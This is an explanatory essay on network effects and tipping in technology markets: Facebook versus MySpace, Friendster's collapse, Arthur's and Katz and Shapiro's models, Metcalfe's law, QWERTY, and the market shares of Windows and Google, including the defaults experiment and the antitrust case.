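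Facebook needed another year to catch up in the United States, where it narrowly passed MySpace in May 2009. Both Los Angeles Times' *Facebook dethrones MySpace* and InternetNews' *Facebook Surges Past MySpace in U.S.* cite Comscore figures, but the first reports a margin of 20,000 visitors and the second 50,000. A month later, Facebook led by more than eight million.

MySpace had barely begun to shrink when Facebook overtook it. In the year to May 2009, Facebook gained 34.7 million American visitors, while the total audience for social networks grew by only 15.2 million, based on figures in Chief Marketer's *Facebook Leapfrogs MySpace, But Not Completely*. More than half of Facebook's gain therefore probably came from people who already used another network. MySpace lost only about 3.5 million visitors, so many people seem to have used both sites for a while.

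The audience of the largest social network, first MySpace and then Facebook, doubled between June 2006 and June 2008. By April 2009 it had reached 307 million, about a year and a half ahead of the earlier trend.

"Worldwide" also needs some qualification. Comscore's list of selected sites leaves out QQ, a Chinese messaging service that, according to boyd and Ellison, became the world's largest social network when it added profiles and visible lists of friends. At the end of 2011, Facebook estimated that it reached over 80% of Internet users in Chile, Turkey and Venezuela and about 60% in the United States and Britain, but less than 15% in Japan, Russia and South Korea. It reached almost nobody in China, which restricted access to the site.

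Facebook's revenue grew with its audience faster than forecasters expected. In 2009 the research firm eMarketer predicted that year's advertising revenue would be $495 million for MySpace and $230 million for Facebook. Facebook later reported total revenue of $777 million for 2009 and $3.7 billion for 2011. News Corporation sold MySpace in June 2011 for about $35 million, according to History of Information's *News Corporation Sells MySpace for $545 Million Loss*. Facebook sold shares to the public on May 18, 2012, raising $16 billion at a peak valuation of over $104 billion, according to InformationWeek's *Facebook History*.

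### How a large network unravels

Friendster kept growing for years after Americans lost interest in it. Comscore counted 24.7 million visitors in June 2007, 89% of them in the Asia-Pacific region, and 37.1 million a year later. Friendster's final collapse began in 2009, after a redesign that coincided with technical problems and the rise of Facebook.

*Social Resilience in Online Communities* (Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2013) studied Friendster's collapse using a copy of its public data that the Internet Archive saved just before the social network closed in 2011. The copy contains 117 million accounts and about 2.6 billion friendships. The paper compared it with smaller datasets from Facebook, MySpace, Orkut (Google's social network) and the blogging site LiveJournal.

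They assumed that each friend on a site gives a user some benefit and that using the site has drawbacks, such as the effort of learning a new design. People leave when the drawbacks outweigh the benefit from their remaining friends. If the drawbacks equal the benefit from two and a half friends, everyone needs at least three friends to stay.

Under this rule, one departure can cause others. Suppose Ann, Ben, Carl and Dora are all friends with each other. Eve is friends with Ann, Ben and Finn, while Finn is friends with Ann, Eve and Gus. Gus has no other friends, so he leaves. Finn then has only two friends, so he leaves too, and Eve leaves for the same reason. The first four stay because each still has three friends.

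Those four people are the network's "3-core". To find a k-core, one removes everyone with fewer than k friends, then everyone whom those removals leave with fewer than k, and so on until everyone remaining has at least k friends in the group. A count of friends alone can be misleading, because a user with 500 friends may lose nearly all of them if those friends have few other connections. The researchers therefore scored each user by the highest k for which that user is in the k-core.

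Friendster was more tightly connected than Facebook. It would have lost 80% of its users only if each needed more than 60 friends on the site to stay, while in the Facebook data a requirement of about 10 was enough. The Facebook data covered only 3 million users, and another team's collection method may have made the network look more fragile than it was. Still, the result does not support the idea that Facebook survived because its network of friendships was harder to break. Garcia and colleagues conclude that network structure cannot explain which sites failed, and that the benefits and drawbacks of using them must have mattered.

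The study also found warning signs in Friendster's growth. The share of new users with only weak connections to the rest of the network rose sharply shortly after the site passed 22 million users, around when it lost popularity in the United States. Before the site reached 80 million accounts, more than half of new users were weakly connected. The total number of accounts was still rising, which hid the problem.

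To reproduce Friendster's collapse, the researchers started with 58 million active users in 2009 and raised the number of friends each user needed to stay by six a month, from 3 to 67. In the model, only 10 million users remained by June 2010, which matched press reports from the time. The decline also closely matched the fall in Google searches for Friendster, which the researchers used because they had no monthly count of active users. But they chose the start and end points to fit the known figures, and they assumed that this requirement rose steadily. The match makes this kind of unravelling plausible but doesn't prove that it happened. If it did, people at the edge of the network left first, those with the most close-knit friends left last, and having a hundred million accounts did little to keep users from leaving once the site got worse for everyone.

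### Why Facebook and not another site?

Unreliability is the best explanation for Friendster's early failure in the United States. People used the site in place of email, and it kept breaking down. Unreliability explains less about MySpace, which attracted a far larger audience before it stalled. Still, former executives quoted in The Daily Beast's *The Untold Story of How Rupert Murdoch Ruined MySpace* say its underlying systems badly needed an update.

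Many writers have argued that Facebook was simply the better product. It probably did become better for most people, but MySpace's users did not find their site unbearable before then. Fortune's *MySpace's doom was in its DNA* (2011) contrasts Facebook's ease of use with MySpace's garish pages, which played music as soon as they opened, but those pages had attracted users a few years earlier. In mid-2008 the average American MySpace user had spent over 11 hours on the site in three months, compared with just under 9 for a Facebook user, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *By the numbers*. By April 2009 Facebook led in total time, with Americans spending 13.9 billion minutes a month there and 5 billion on MySpace.

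Facebook's own explanation stresses real names. The company told investors that people who use their real identity behave better and have more meaningful experiences. A survey that boyd and Ellison cite found that Facebook users trusted their site more than MySpace users trusted theirs, and were more willing to share information. Friendster also wanted real identities, but its attempt to enforce them drove people away. Facebook had the advantage of starting with college email addresses, so most of its users had only known it as a site where people used their real identities.

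MySpace's former managers blame its owner, News Corporation, for the site's decline. In August 2006 Google agreed to pay $900 million to supply search and advertising on MySpace. A summary of a Reuters investigation in Longform's *Yinka Adegoke* calls the deal disastrous because it required huge numbers of page views and advertisements everywhere. Simplifying the site so that people found things in fewer clicks would have made those targets harder to meet. Khan (2011), in *The collapse of Myspace and its legacy*, doubts that the new owner was at fault, since MySpace had come out of a business that chased quick revenue from the start. The former managers also have an interest in blaming someone else.

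Luck helped Facebook. A public panic about sexual predators hurt MySpace's reputation after 2005, just as Facebook was preparing to open to everyone. boyd and Ellison think the fears were exaggerated. Friendster might have solved its technical problems if Abrams had sold it to Google, but that might not have been enough, since Google's engineers could not win a lasting American audience for the company's own social network, Orkut.

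Facebook's launch at colleges is the best-supported explanation, because only it explains how a small network could survive next to one nearly five times its size. It does not explain why Facebook kept growing at 7% or 8% a month in 2008 while MySpace did not grow. Translation, a simpler design and MySpace's need for page views all probably contributed, but they came too close together for audience figures to show which mattered most.

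## How can a small lead become almost the whole market?

Microsoft, Google and Facebook each turned a modest lead into most of a market, and there is little sign that any of them did it with one great leap in quality. When a market with several rivals moves towards one dominant supplier, economists call this tipping. It depends on increasing returns, meaning that the further ahead a product is, the easier its next gain becomes. A market can therefore tip quickly even if its products never change.

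### Winning without improving

Imagine two equally good products, A and B, that people buy in successive groups. Each buyer asks two people from the previous group what they use. If both use the same product, the buyer gets that one. If they disagree, the buyer asks another two. When A's share of the previous group is s, the chance that a buyer chooses A is:

s² ÷ (s² + (1 − s)²)

If s is the share of the first group that bought A, the chance that both people use A is s², and the chance that both use B is (1 − s)². If 60% of the first group bought A, A's expected share of the next group is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%.

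The table shows A's share through seven more groups. In the last two columns, some buyers are loyal, meaning they buy their favourite whatever other people use. Half of the loyal buyers prefer A and half prefer B.

| Group | Start at 51% | Start at 60% | Start at 60%, with 40% of buyers loyal | Start at 60%, with 60% of buyers loyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
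| 1 later | 52.0% | 69.2% | 61.5% | 57.7% |
| 2 later | 54.0% | 83.5% | 63.1% | 56.0% |
| 3 later | 57.9% | 96.2% | 64.8% | 54.7% |
| 4 later | 65.5% | 99.8% | 66.3% | 53.8% |
| 5 later | 78.2% | 100.0% | 67.7% | 53.0% |
| 6 later | 92.8% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 52.4% |
| 7 later | 99.4% | 100.0% | 69.8% | 51.9% |

If A starts with 60% of the market, it has almost all of it after three rounds, although it is no better than at the start. If A starts with 51%, it gains one percentage point in the first round and nearly fifteen in the sixth. Someone who began watching late might look for a product breakthrough that never happened.

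If A and B each start with exactly 50% of the market, chance decides which one gets ahead. When each buyer is equally likely to choose either product, a group of 100 will split 55 to 45 or more unevenly over a third of the time, and the lead is as likely to go to B as to A. If A gets 55%, its share should reach 96% in four rounds.

Differences in taste can stop the process. If 40% of buyers are loyal, A's share levels off at about 72%, and if 60% are loyal, A's lead shrinks until the market is evenly divided. Multi-homing, or using both products, has a similar effect because a newcomer can then reach everyone with either one. For example, web browsers can display JPEG, GIF and PNG pictures, and all three formats have survived for years.

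Quality still matters in this model, but mostly early on, before either product has a large lead. Suppose B is good enough that 60% of buyers would choose it if the two products had equal shares, which means multiplying (1 − s)² by 1.5 in the formula. A now needs more than 60% of the market to keep growing. Starting from 65%, it wins even though it is worse, but from 55% it drops to about 5% in four rounds.

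### Arthur's model of chance and lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of this process, published in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. He wrote the first version at IIASA, an Austrian research institute, which reports that the paper went through 14 rewrites in six years because it so challenged conventional economics.

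Two technologies compete for buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Each buyer chooses whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

Suppose buyers are choosing between two technologies, A and B. Each buyer's favourite is worth $9 more to them than the other, and each previous user adds $1 to a technology's value. Buyers who find the two equally valuable choose their favourite. Until one technology is ten users ahead, everyone chooses their favourite, and the lead rises and falls at random. Once A is ten users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A. That adds to A's lead, so every later buyer chooses A too.

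On average, it takes 100 buyers for one technology to get ten ahead, so the count might then be 55 to 45. If A leads, the next 900 buyers all choose it, which gives it 955 of the first 1,000 users. Arthur calls this lock-in. More generally, lock-in means that users stay with a product because switching is too expensive or too much trouble, even if a better one exists.

An observer who knows everyone's preferences can work out the odds but not the winner. If buyers who favour B prefer it by only $4, A needs a lead of five to win them over, while B still needs a lead of ten to win over the others. This gives A a two in three chance of winning. Arthur warns in the first version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), against assuming that a dominant technology must have been the best one. His example is the petrol car, which he thinks gained a small, temporary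 lead over steam in the 1890s and might have been the worse choice in the long run.

Markets do not always tip in the model. If a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, buyers switch to the less popular one. Hydroelectric power works this way, because the best dam sites run out. Two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of further adoption eventually level off.

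Arthur assumed that nobody owned or priced either technology, which doesn't fit Windows or Google. An owner of B could cut its price while A was only a few users ahead, and recover the money later if B won. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can solve many of the problems that economists blame on network effects. But an owner of A could cut its price too, and would already have more customers.

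### Expectations and compatibility

In Arthur's model, buyers look only at past sales, but real buyers also think about what other people will buy. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) puts these expectations at the centre of its model. It distinguishes direct network effects, as with telephones, from indirect ones, as when a popular computer attracts more software.

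In their model, a person is willing to pay a basic amount for the product, plus an extra amount that depends on how many users they expect it to have. Sellers decide how much to sell, taking those expectations as given. An outcome is an equilibrium only if the expectations turn out to be right.

Suppose the keenest buyer would pay $10 for a product with no other users, and there are another thousand potential buyers for each dollar below that. A network of 10,000 users adds $20 to what each person will pay, and one of 20,000 adds $30. (With n thousand users, the bonus is 60n ÷ (n + 20) dollars.) Production costs nothing. Katz and Shapiro's equations then give these results:

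| Market | Customers | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller has everyone | 20,000 | $20.00 | $400,000 |
| Two sellers, incompatible products | 10,000 each | $10.00 | $100,000 |
| Two sellers, compatible products | about 15,500 each | about $15.50 | about $240,000 |

The first two rows describe the same products and buyers. Whether one firm dominates or the market splits evenly depends on which outcome everyone expects. If one firm dominates, a newcomer could not win customers even by giving its product away. The leader's customers pay $20 for a bonus of $30, so they are $10 better off than they would be with a free product that nobody else used.

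The third row shows why a leader may refuse to make its product compatible. Compatibility puts all users in one network and increases total sales by more than half, but the leader's profit falls from $400,000 to $240,000. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society as a whole. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. In a survey of the subject, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably seek incompatibility too often.

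This helps explain why the Internet and Windows developed so differently. TCP/IP made networks compatible, so customers of even the smallest access provider could reach everyone. Windows programs were mostly incompatible with rival systems, so Microsoft kept most of the benefits of having so many users.

Expectations may also have helped the IBM PC overtake older CP/M machines. Living Economics, a teaching site, suggests that buyers expected IBM's computer to succeed because of the company's reputation, though it offers this only as a casual observation. Tests of product quality would not measure this kind of advantage.

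### How much is a larger network worth?

Tipping is stronger if users gain a lot from joining the larger of two networks, but people have long disputed how much they gain. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, claimed that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. In a network of n people, each can connect to n − 1 others, so there are roughly n² possible connections, counting each direction separately.

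Metcalfe used the idea around 1980 to persuade customers to install networks large enough to be useful. If each user costs C to connect and each connection is worth A, the network's value, An², exceeds its cost, Cn, once it has more than C ÷ A users. An Ethernet card cost $5,000 in 1980, so if each connection was worth $100, a network needed more than 50 users to be worthwhile. By 1982 a card cost $1,000, which lowered the threshold to 10.

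*Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly, 2006) argues that Metcalfe's formula greatly overstates the value of large networks. The formula wrongly treats all connections as equally valuable, as Odlyzko and Tilly had explained a year earlier. Most people care about only a few of the others on a network. Suppose a user's most valuable contact is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on. A thousand contacts are then worth about 7.5 in total, and a million only about 14.4. In a network of n users, the value to each user therefore grows like log n, and the value of the whole network like n log n.

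Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) gives the example of two separate networks with 1,048,576 members each. Joining them doubles their combined value under Metcalfe's formula, but raises it by only 5% under his critics' formula, n log n. Under Metcalfe's formula, a network with 100 million users is also worth twice as much to each user as one with 50 million. Under the critics' formula, it is worth only about 4% more. If the critics are right, a rival with half as many users could make up the difference with a slightly better design.

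Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly also argued that if Metcalfe were right, two networks ought to connect whatever their sizes. Under his formula, the large network's members would together gain as much as the small network's members, so the large network would have no reason to refuse. Van Hove (2014) considers this argument flawed. Katz and Shapiro's model also weakens it, because a leader may earn less after connecting even if users gain.

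Metcalfe (2006) admitted in his reply, *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, that nobody had tested his formula against real data. He called it a "vision thing" that applied mostly to small networks, and suggested that a very large network might even lose value as it filled up with unwanted messages. Van Hove (2016) points out that Metcalfe's critics had no such data either.

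Metcalfe later fitted his formula to Facebook's revenue from 2004 to 2013. *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2015) compared four formulas using data from Facebook and Tencent, the Chinese company that owns QQ and WeChat, and found that n² fitted best. In another paper in 2016, Van Hove adjusted for the quality of the services, and n² fitted best by a wider margin.

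With data up to 2020, n³ replaced n² as the best fit for Facebook's revenue, according to Zhang and Xu (2023) in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*. As a share of the data's range, the typical error was 2.6% for n³, 5.7% for n² and 14.3% for n log n. For Tencent, n⁴ fitted slightly better than n³. LinkedIn, a smaller network, fitted n log n best in its early years and n² later.

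These tests are weak evidence of how much users gain from a larger network, because they use revenue, which measures what the company earns. Facebook's revenue per user rose from $8.97 in 2014 to $30.70 in 2020, and better advertising tools may explain some of that rise. Tencent's revenue rose by 19% in 2019 while its number of monthly users fell slightly, which no formula based only on the number of users can explain. A fairer test would measure how much people would pay for access to networks of different sizes on the same date.

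### The QWERTY dispute

If chance can decide which product wins, the winner might be the worse one. The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes found that an alphabetical keyboard made his typewriter jam. In 1873 he rearranged the keys so that the typing bars for most words came from different directions. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned to use them, teachers taught the layout, and other manufacturers copied it.

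August Dvorak introduced a rival to the QWERTY layout in 1932 that was reportedly 35% faster, but few people adopted it. The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He argued that the market had settled on the wrong system, because each typist wanted the layout that employers had and each employer wanted the one that typists knew. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard repaid its cost within ten days of full-time work.

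Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that Dvorak's keyboard had never been shown to be much better. They found that the Navy's report did not treat its groups of typists alike, and that Dvorak himself was the Navy's leading expert on this kind of study. In a 1956 government test, typists who switched to his keyboard took more than 25 days to regain their old speed. With further training, typists who had stayed with QWERTY improved more than those who had switched.

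These objections badly weaken the claim that QWERTY is a costly mistake, but they do not refute Arthur's model, since a market can tip to one of two equally good keyboards. Liebowitz and Margolis set a demanding test for harmful lock-in. A better alternative must exist, people must know about it, and the benefit must exceed the cost of switching. Staying with QWERTY is sensible if retraining costs more than the new keyboard would save.

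A looser test is whether people would have chosen differently at the start, knowing what they know now. A market could fail this test even if switching would no longer be worthwhile. The test is also much harder to apply, because nobody knows how good the losing technology would have become if people had kept developing it.

### One leader after another

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that many software markets have one dominant product at a time. They call this "serial monopoly", in which a leader holds most of the market until a clearly better product replaces it. WordStar, WordPerfect and Word dominated word processing in turn. On this view, even a product with 90% of the market can face strong competition.

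Fast growth makes a newcomer more likely to overtake the leader. Suppose one product has an entire market, and a newcomer then wins 70% of new customers without persuading any existing ones to switch. If the number of customers doubles every year, the newcomer has more than half of them after two years. If the number grows by 10% a year, reaching that share takes 14 years. Leaders may therefore be easy to replace in a young industry and much harder once most people have joined.

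A change in technology can also help a newcomer. When PC users moved from DOS to Windows, they had to buy new software anyway, so leaving WordPerfect cost them less. But the company that owned the old leading product may also own the new one, as Microsoft did when Windows replaced MS-DOS.

If serial monopoly is right, a leader should lose its position soon after a clearly better rival appears, whereas if lock-in is right, it should survive rivals that reviewers and new users prefer. A long period of dominance fits both theories, because the leader may have stayed the best. Excel's victory over Lotus 1-2-3 fits serial monopoly, but the change to Windows also helped Excel, so the case doesn't show that quality alone was enough.

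### Operating systems, search and social networks

A large market share does not by itself show that a market has tipped. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* proposes comparing a market's concentration with what it would have been without indirect network effects. No such comparison is available for Windows, Google and Facebook together, but their network effects clearly differ.

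Windows had a strong indirect network effect, which created the applications barrier to entry. The effect covered the whole market, and few people ran two operating systems on one computer. A tipping model would predict a share like Microsoft's, which was more than 90%. But nobody needs every program written for Windows, so the benefit of each additional program eventually becomes small. This may be one reason Apple could survive with a small share. Another may be that some customers strongly preferred its computers.

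Search has a much weaker network effect, because people gain nothing directly when their friends use the same search engine. But more searches attract more advertisers, whose money can pay for better results or for contracts with other websites. Searches also produce data that may improve the results, and default settings can keep people from trying a rival.

Google's share of searches in the United States rose steadily and then stopped at around 65%, which does not look like tipping. If the market had been tipping, Google's share should have risen faster after it passed 50% and continued well beyond 65%. Google's much larger share in many European countries fits tipping better, but network effects still explain less about Google than about Windows.

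Facebook's network effect is strong and direct but local, so individual colleges could tip to Facebook while MySpace led nationally. MySpace's lead was also less protected because people could multi-home, using both sites while their friends were moving to Facebook.

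## How long have the leads lasted?

Microsoft, Google and Facebook have stayed ahead for much longer than MySpace, which led social networking for only about three years even though network effects favoured it. Microsoft has supplied the main operating system for personal computers since the early 1980s, Google has handled most American searches since 2007, and Facebook passed MySpace worldwide in 2008. Whether they still dominated in 2026 depends on which market one measures.

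Most of the recent market share figures come from StatCounter, a company whose tracking code runs on more than 1.5 million websites. StatCounter counts page views, not people or devices (Windows Latest, *No, Windows did not fall below 60% market share*, 2026), so someone who opens 200 pages a day counts as much as twenty people who open ten each. It also infers each visitor's operating system from a line of text that the browser sends, and sometimes gets it wrong.

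### Windows on PCs and on all devices

StatCounter's *Android challenges Windows as world's most popular operating system* (2017) gives Windows 84.1% of web use on desktops and laptops in February 2017, but only 38.6% when phones and tablets are included. Fortune (2017) reported that Android, Google's operating system for phones, passed Windows by 0.02 percentage points the next month. The table adds 2026 figures from Windows Latest and from Sina's *StatCounter：2026年7月Windows全球份额27.59%，半年下跌7.4％* (2026), a Chinese news item on StatCounter's data.

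| Month | Windows, desktops and laptops | Windows, all devices | Android, all devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | – | 82% | 2.2% |
| February 2017 | 84.1% | 38.6% | 37.4% |
| March 2017 | – | 37.91% | 37.93% |
| January 2026 | – | 34.99% | – |
| April 2026 | about 79% | – | – |
| June 2026 | 72% (revised) | – | – |
| July 2026 | – | 27.59% | 41.44% |

In February 2017, Windows had 84.1% of desktop use and 38.6% of all use, so desktops and laptops must have made up about 46% of all use (38.6 ÷ 84.1). Even if every one of those computers had run Windows, its share of all devices would have dropped from 82% to 46% in five years. The move to phones and tablets therefore accounts for at least 36 of the 43 percentage points that Windows lost. Windows could lose share this way without losing any users, if people used phones in addition to their PCs.

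Windows held up best where many people already owned PCs. In February 2017 it still led across all devices in North America, with 40.7%, and in Europe, with 51.8%. In Asia, where many people first went online with a phone, Android had 51.8% and Windows 29.8%. StatCounter's chief executive said that Windows had won on desktop computers but that the competition had since moved beyond them.

The figures for 2026 are much less reliable. StatCounter first reported that Windows had 56.55% of desktop use in June, down from about 79% in April, but it had classed another 21.45% as "Unknown", which probably included many Windows PCs. StatCounter then corrected the Windows figure to 72%, and Windows Latest expected it to rise further. Galov's *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share* gives Windows 76.36% and Apple about 16.8%.

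The figures for all devices also vary too much for any one month to be reliable. They show Windows at 28.43% in August 2025, nearly 35% in November, 28.79% in March 2026 and over 30% in May. People don't replace their computers that quickly, so part of the drop to 27.59% in July may be an error too, but the decline since 2012 is far too large to be explained by such errors.

The shift to phones did more to limit Microsoft's lead than rivals or courts did. Apple and others have taken some of the desktop market, but Windows' share of PCs in 2017 was still roughly what it had been in 1999, when Judge Jackson put it well above 80% with Macintoshes included. The restrictions from *United States v. Microsoft* were imposed and expired between those years. The applications barrier still protected Windows on PCs, but it did little to protect it on phones. Programs written for a keyboard and mouse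 were of little use on a small touch screen, so developers had to write new ones anyway.

### Google's share of search

Google's lead has been much steadier. MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* averages StatCounter's monthly figures and puts Google between 89.81% and 92.63% of worldwide search in every year since 2010. Its share was lowest in 2014 and 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it averaged 90.42%, while Microsoft's Bing had 4.85%. Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* gives 91.05% for October.

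Other ways of measuring give lower shares, as this table shows. The American and desktop figures come from Search Engine Journal. The panel figure comes from *Market or Markets?* (Hu, Gleason and colleagues, 2024), which collected the browsing histories of a group of US residents.

| What is measured | Google's share |
|---|---|
| Worldwide, all devices, October 2026 | 91.05% |
| United States, all devices | 84.13% |
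| Worldwide, desktop only | about 82% |
| Searches by a panel of US residents | 71.8% |

StatCounter counts visits to websites from search engines, whereas Hu and colleagues counted searches. The 65% that Comscore reported for the United States around 2010 was also a share of searches, so the gap between that figure and StatCounter's 84% doesn't show that Google gained 19 points.

All these shares leave out specialised services, such as travel sites and online shops. Google has argued that these services belong in the same market, because someone looking for a flight or a pair of shoes can start at one of them. Hu and colleagues tested this by dividing searches into 30 subjects and checking where people began. In 24 of the 30, people started at Google more than half the time, so Google seems to be the usual starting point even for many searches where it has specialised competitors.

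### Why people stay with Google

Google's long lead has three main explanations. Google may simply be better than its rivals. It may also benefit from having more users, because their clicks show which results were useful. This information improves the ranking, which attracts more users. The third explanation is that many browsers and phones use Google unless someone changes the setting. Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices.

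All three explanations predict that Google stays ahead, so market shares alone can't distinguish between them. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tried to do so with a field experiment on Americans recruited online in March and April 2024. They released the first version of their results in January 2025.

The participants used Chrome or Microsoft Edge on a desktop or laptop. They installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, and the final analysis covers the 1,461 people who kept it for two months. Before the experiment, 96% of participants made most of their searches on Google. The researchers divided the Google users at random into four main groups:

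- The control group (52 people) only learned how to change their bookmarks.
- The active choice group (149) had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then received instructions for setting it.
- The default change group (136) could earn $10 by making Bing their default and using it for two days. Nobody reminded them to switch back.
- The switch bonus group (1,059) could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. After that, they had to choose a default again, with no money at stake.

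Only 1.2% of the active choice group switched to Bing. If people had stayed with Google just because changing a setting was tiresome, many more should have switched when the researchers walked them through it.

A small payment had a much larger effect.

| Offer to Google users | Bing's share |
|---|---|
| Free choice, no payment | 1.2% |
| $1 for two weeks | 31% |
| $10 for two weeks | 64% |
| $25 for two weeks | 74% |

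Many people evidently thought the two search engines were almost equally good, since they would switch for a dollar. About a quarter stayed with Google even when offered $25, so they either strongly preferred it or did not want the bother of switching.

After two weeks with Bing, 33% of those who had switched for $10 chose to keep it without further payment. That is about a fifth of everyone who received the offer, while 1.2% of the people who had to choose without trying Bing chose it. In a later survey of people who had kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

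The default change group showed how much inattention affects people's choices. In this group, 81% took the $10, which required them to use Bing for only two days. After two weeks 60% of them were still using it, and after two months 46% were. Asked why, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

### Separating quality, data and defaults

The researchers used these results to build a model of how people choose. For someone whose browser starts with Google, Bing's long-run share is:

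Bing's share = (1 − φ) × S

Here φ is the fraction of people who never think about their search engine, which the researchers estimated at 34%, and S is the share of everyone else who believe Bing is worth switching to. If only 2% of them believe this before trying Bing, its share is 0.66 × 2%, or 1.3%. If they all tried it and 30% preferred it, its share would rise to about 20%. A default therefore keeps some people from choosing a search engine at all and many others from finding out which one they prefer.

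The model also predicts what would happen to the American desktop market under different rules. It treats Google and Bing as the only search engines, and Bing starts with an 11% share.

| Change | Gain in Bing's share (points) | Effect on users, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays attention, switches at no cost and knows how good both are | 13 | $6 better off |
| Chrome asks people to choose when they install it | 1.3 | slightly better off |
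| Every browser starts with Bing | 39 | $73 worse off |
| Every browser starts with Bing, then asks people to choose | 15 | about the same |

Google would still have 76% of the market in the first case, so quality, as users see it, explains most of its lead. Mistaken beliefs and inattention explain a smaller part, though without them Bing's share would double. The table also shows why Google might pay billions to be the default even though hardly anyone switches when asked. Google would lose very little of the market if a neutral menu replaced its default, but over a third of the market if Bing became the default.

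User data mattered less. The researchers used Bing's internal records to measure how often people clicked on a result for queries that were new to Bing, and found that the gains shrank steadily as Bing gathered more data. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In a separate test, they reversed the order of the results on each Bing page for some of the people they had paid to use it. Those people rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

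The evidence on data is the weakest part of the study. The estimate relies on strong assumptions, and the test of reversed results could have missed a drop of up to nine points. The evidence also covers only clicks and queries, not other benefits of size, such as spreading the cost of a huge index over more users. Even Google lacks click records for some searches, because 15% of each day's searches are new to it, according to Colorlib.

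Allcott and colleagues did not test phones, where switching may be harder and Google's contract with Apple applies. Their participants were also more educated than average and regularly took paid surveys, so a dollar may have tempted them more than it would other people. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in lawsuits. Still, it is hard to explain why so many people kept Bing after trying it if Google's lead rests on quality alone.

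### United States v. Google

The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020 over contracts that made it the default search engine. On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general web search. He found that the contracts covered about half of American searches, so rivals could not reach enough users to compete.

He announced remedies in September 2025. He refused the government's requests to ban payments for default status and to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser. Google could go on paying Apple and others as long as the contracts were not exclusive, and he later limited default contracts to one year. Google also had to share some of its search data with competitors and supply them with results. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, 2026) calls this a cautious approach to Google's dominance.

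If the field experiment's result holds, the data sharing will help Bing very little. A company that starts with less data might gain more, because a search engine improves more from its first clicks than from later ones. Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, notes that the order may cover AI companies such as OpenAI. The continued payments probably matter more to Bing than the data sharing, since they let Google keep most people from trying another search engine.

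Both sides appealed. Google argues that it won by building a better search engine and that its contracts did not stop phone makers or browser developers from promoting Bing, Mediafax reports. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), the government wants the D.C. Circuit to uphold the ruling but stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others. A group of states has also asked for a ban on default payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their warning that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

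Google filed its last written argument in the search appeal in October 2026 (Koenig 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). Google and the Justice Department had jointly asked the court to hear them as early as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They were still arguing over how to carry out Judge Mehta's order. More than a year after he announced it, Google's worldwide search share had not fallen.

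### Has AI chat taken searches from Google?

People can now ask a chatbot how long to boil an egg instead of using a search engine. Searchlab reports that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and a later count from Colorlib gives 1.2 billion. These figures don't show how many searches Google has lost, because people also use ChatGPT for things they never did with Google, such as writing letters and fixing computer programs.

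Google's steady share of search is not good evidence of whether it is losing searches to chatbots. Suppose people make 100 searches, 90 of them on Google, and then move a fifth of their searches on every search engine to a chatbot. Google now handles 72 of the remaining 80 searches, so its share is still 90%. StatCounter's figures therefore might not show a large loss. In 2024 they did show a drop in Google's share, which many people blamed on ChatGPT, but it turned out to be another reporting error, according to Windows Latest.

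The best-known sign of a real loss came in May 2025, when Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified in the Google case that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the month before for the first time. He blamed AI services. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both claims could be true if some iPhone owners had moved from Safari to Google's own app. Each company also had a motive for its claim, since Apple wanted to keep receiving payments from Google and Google wanted to reassure investors.

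Google's income has not fallen in this way so far. Its advertising revenue was $294.7 billion in 2025, about 11% more than the year before. Colorlib puts Google's total at more than 5 trillion searches a year. Perplexity, a company that answers questions with AI and links to its sources, handles about 780 million a month, or less than 0.2% as many. ChatGPT is a much bigger threat, but we can't tell from its number of users how many questions they would otherwise have typed into Google. The clearest test would be to compare the same people's searches before and after they started using a chatbot.

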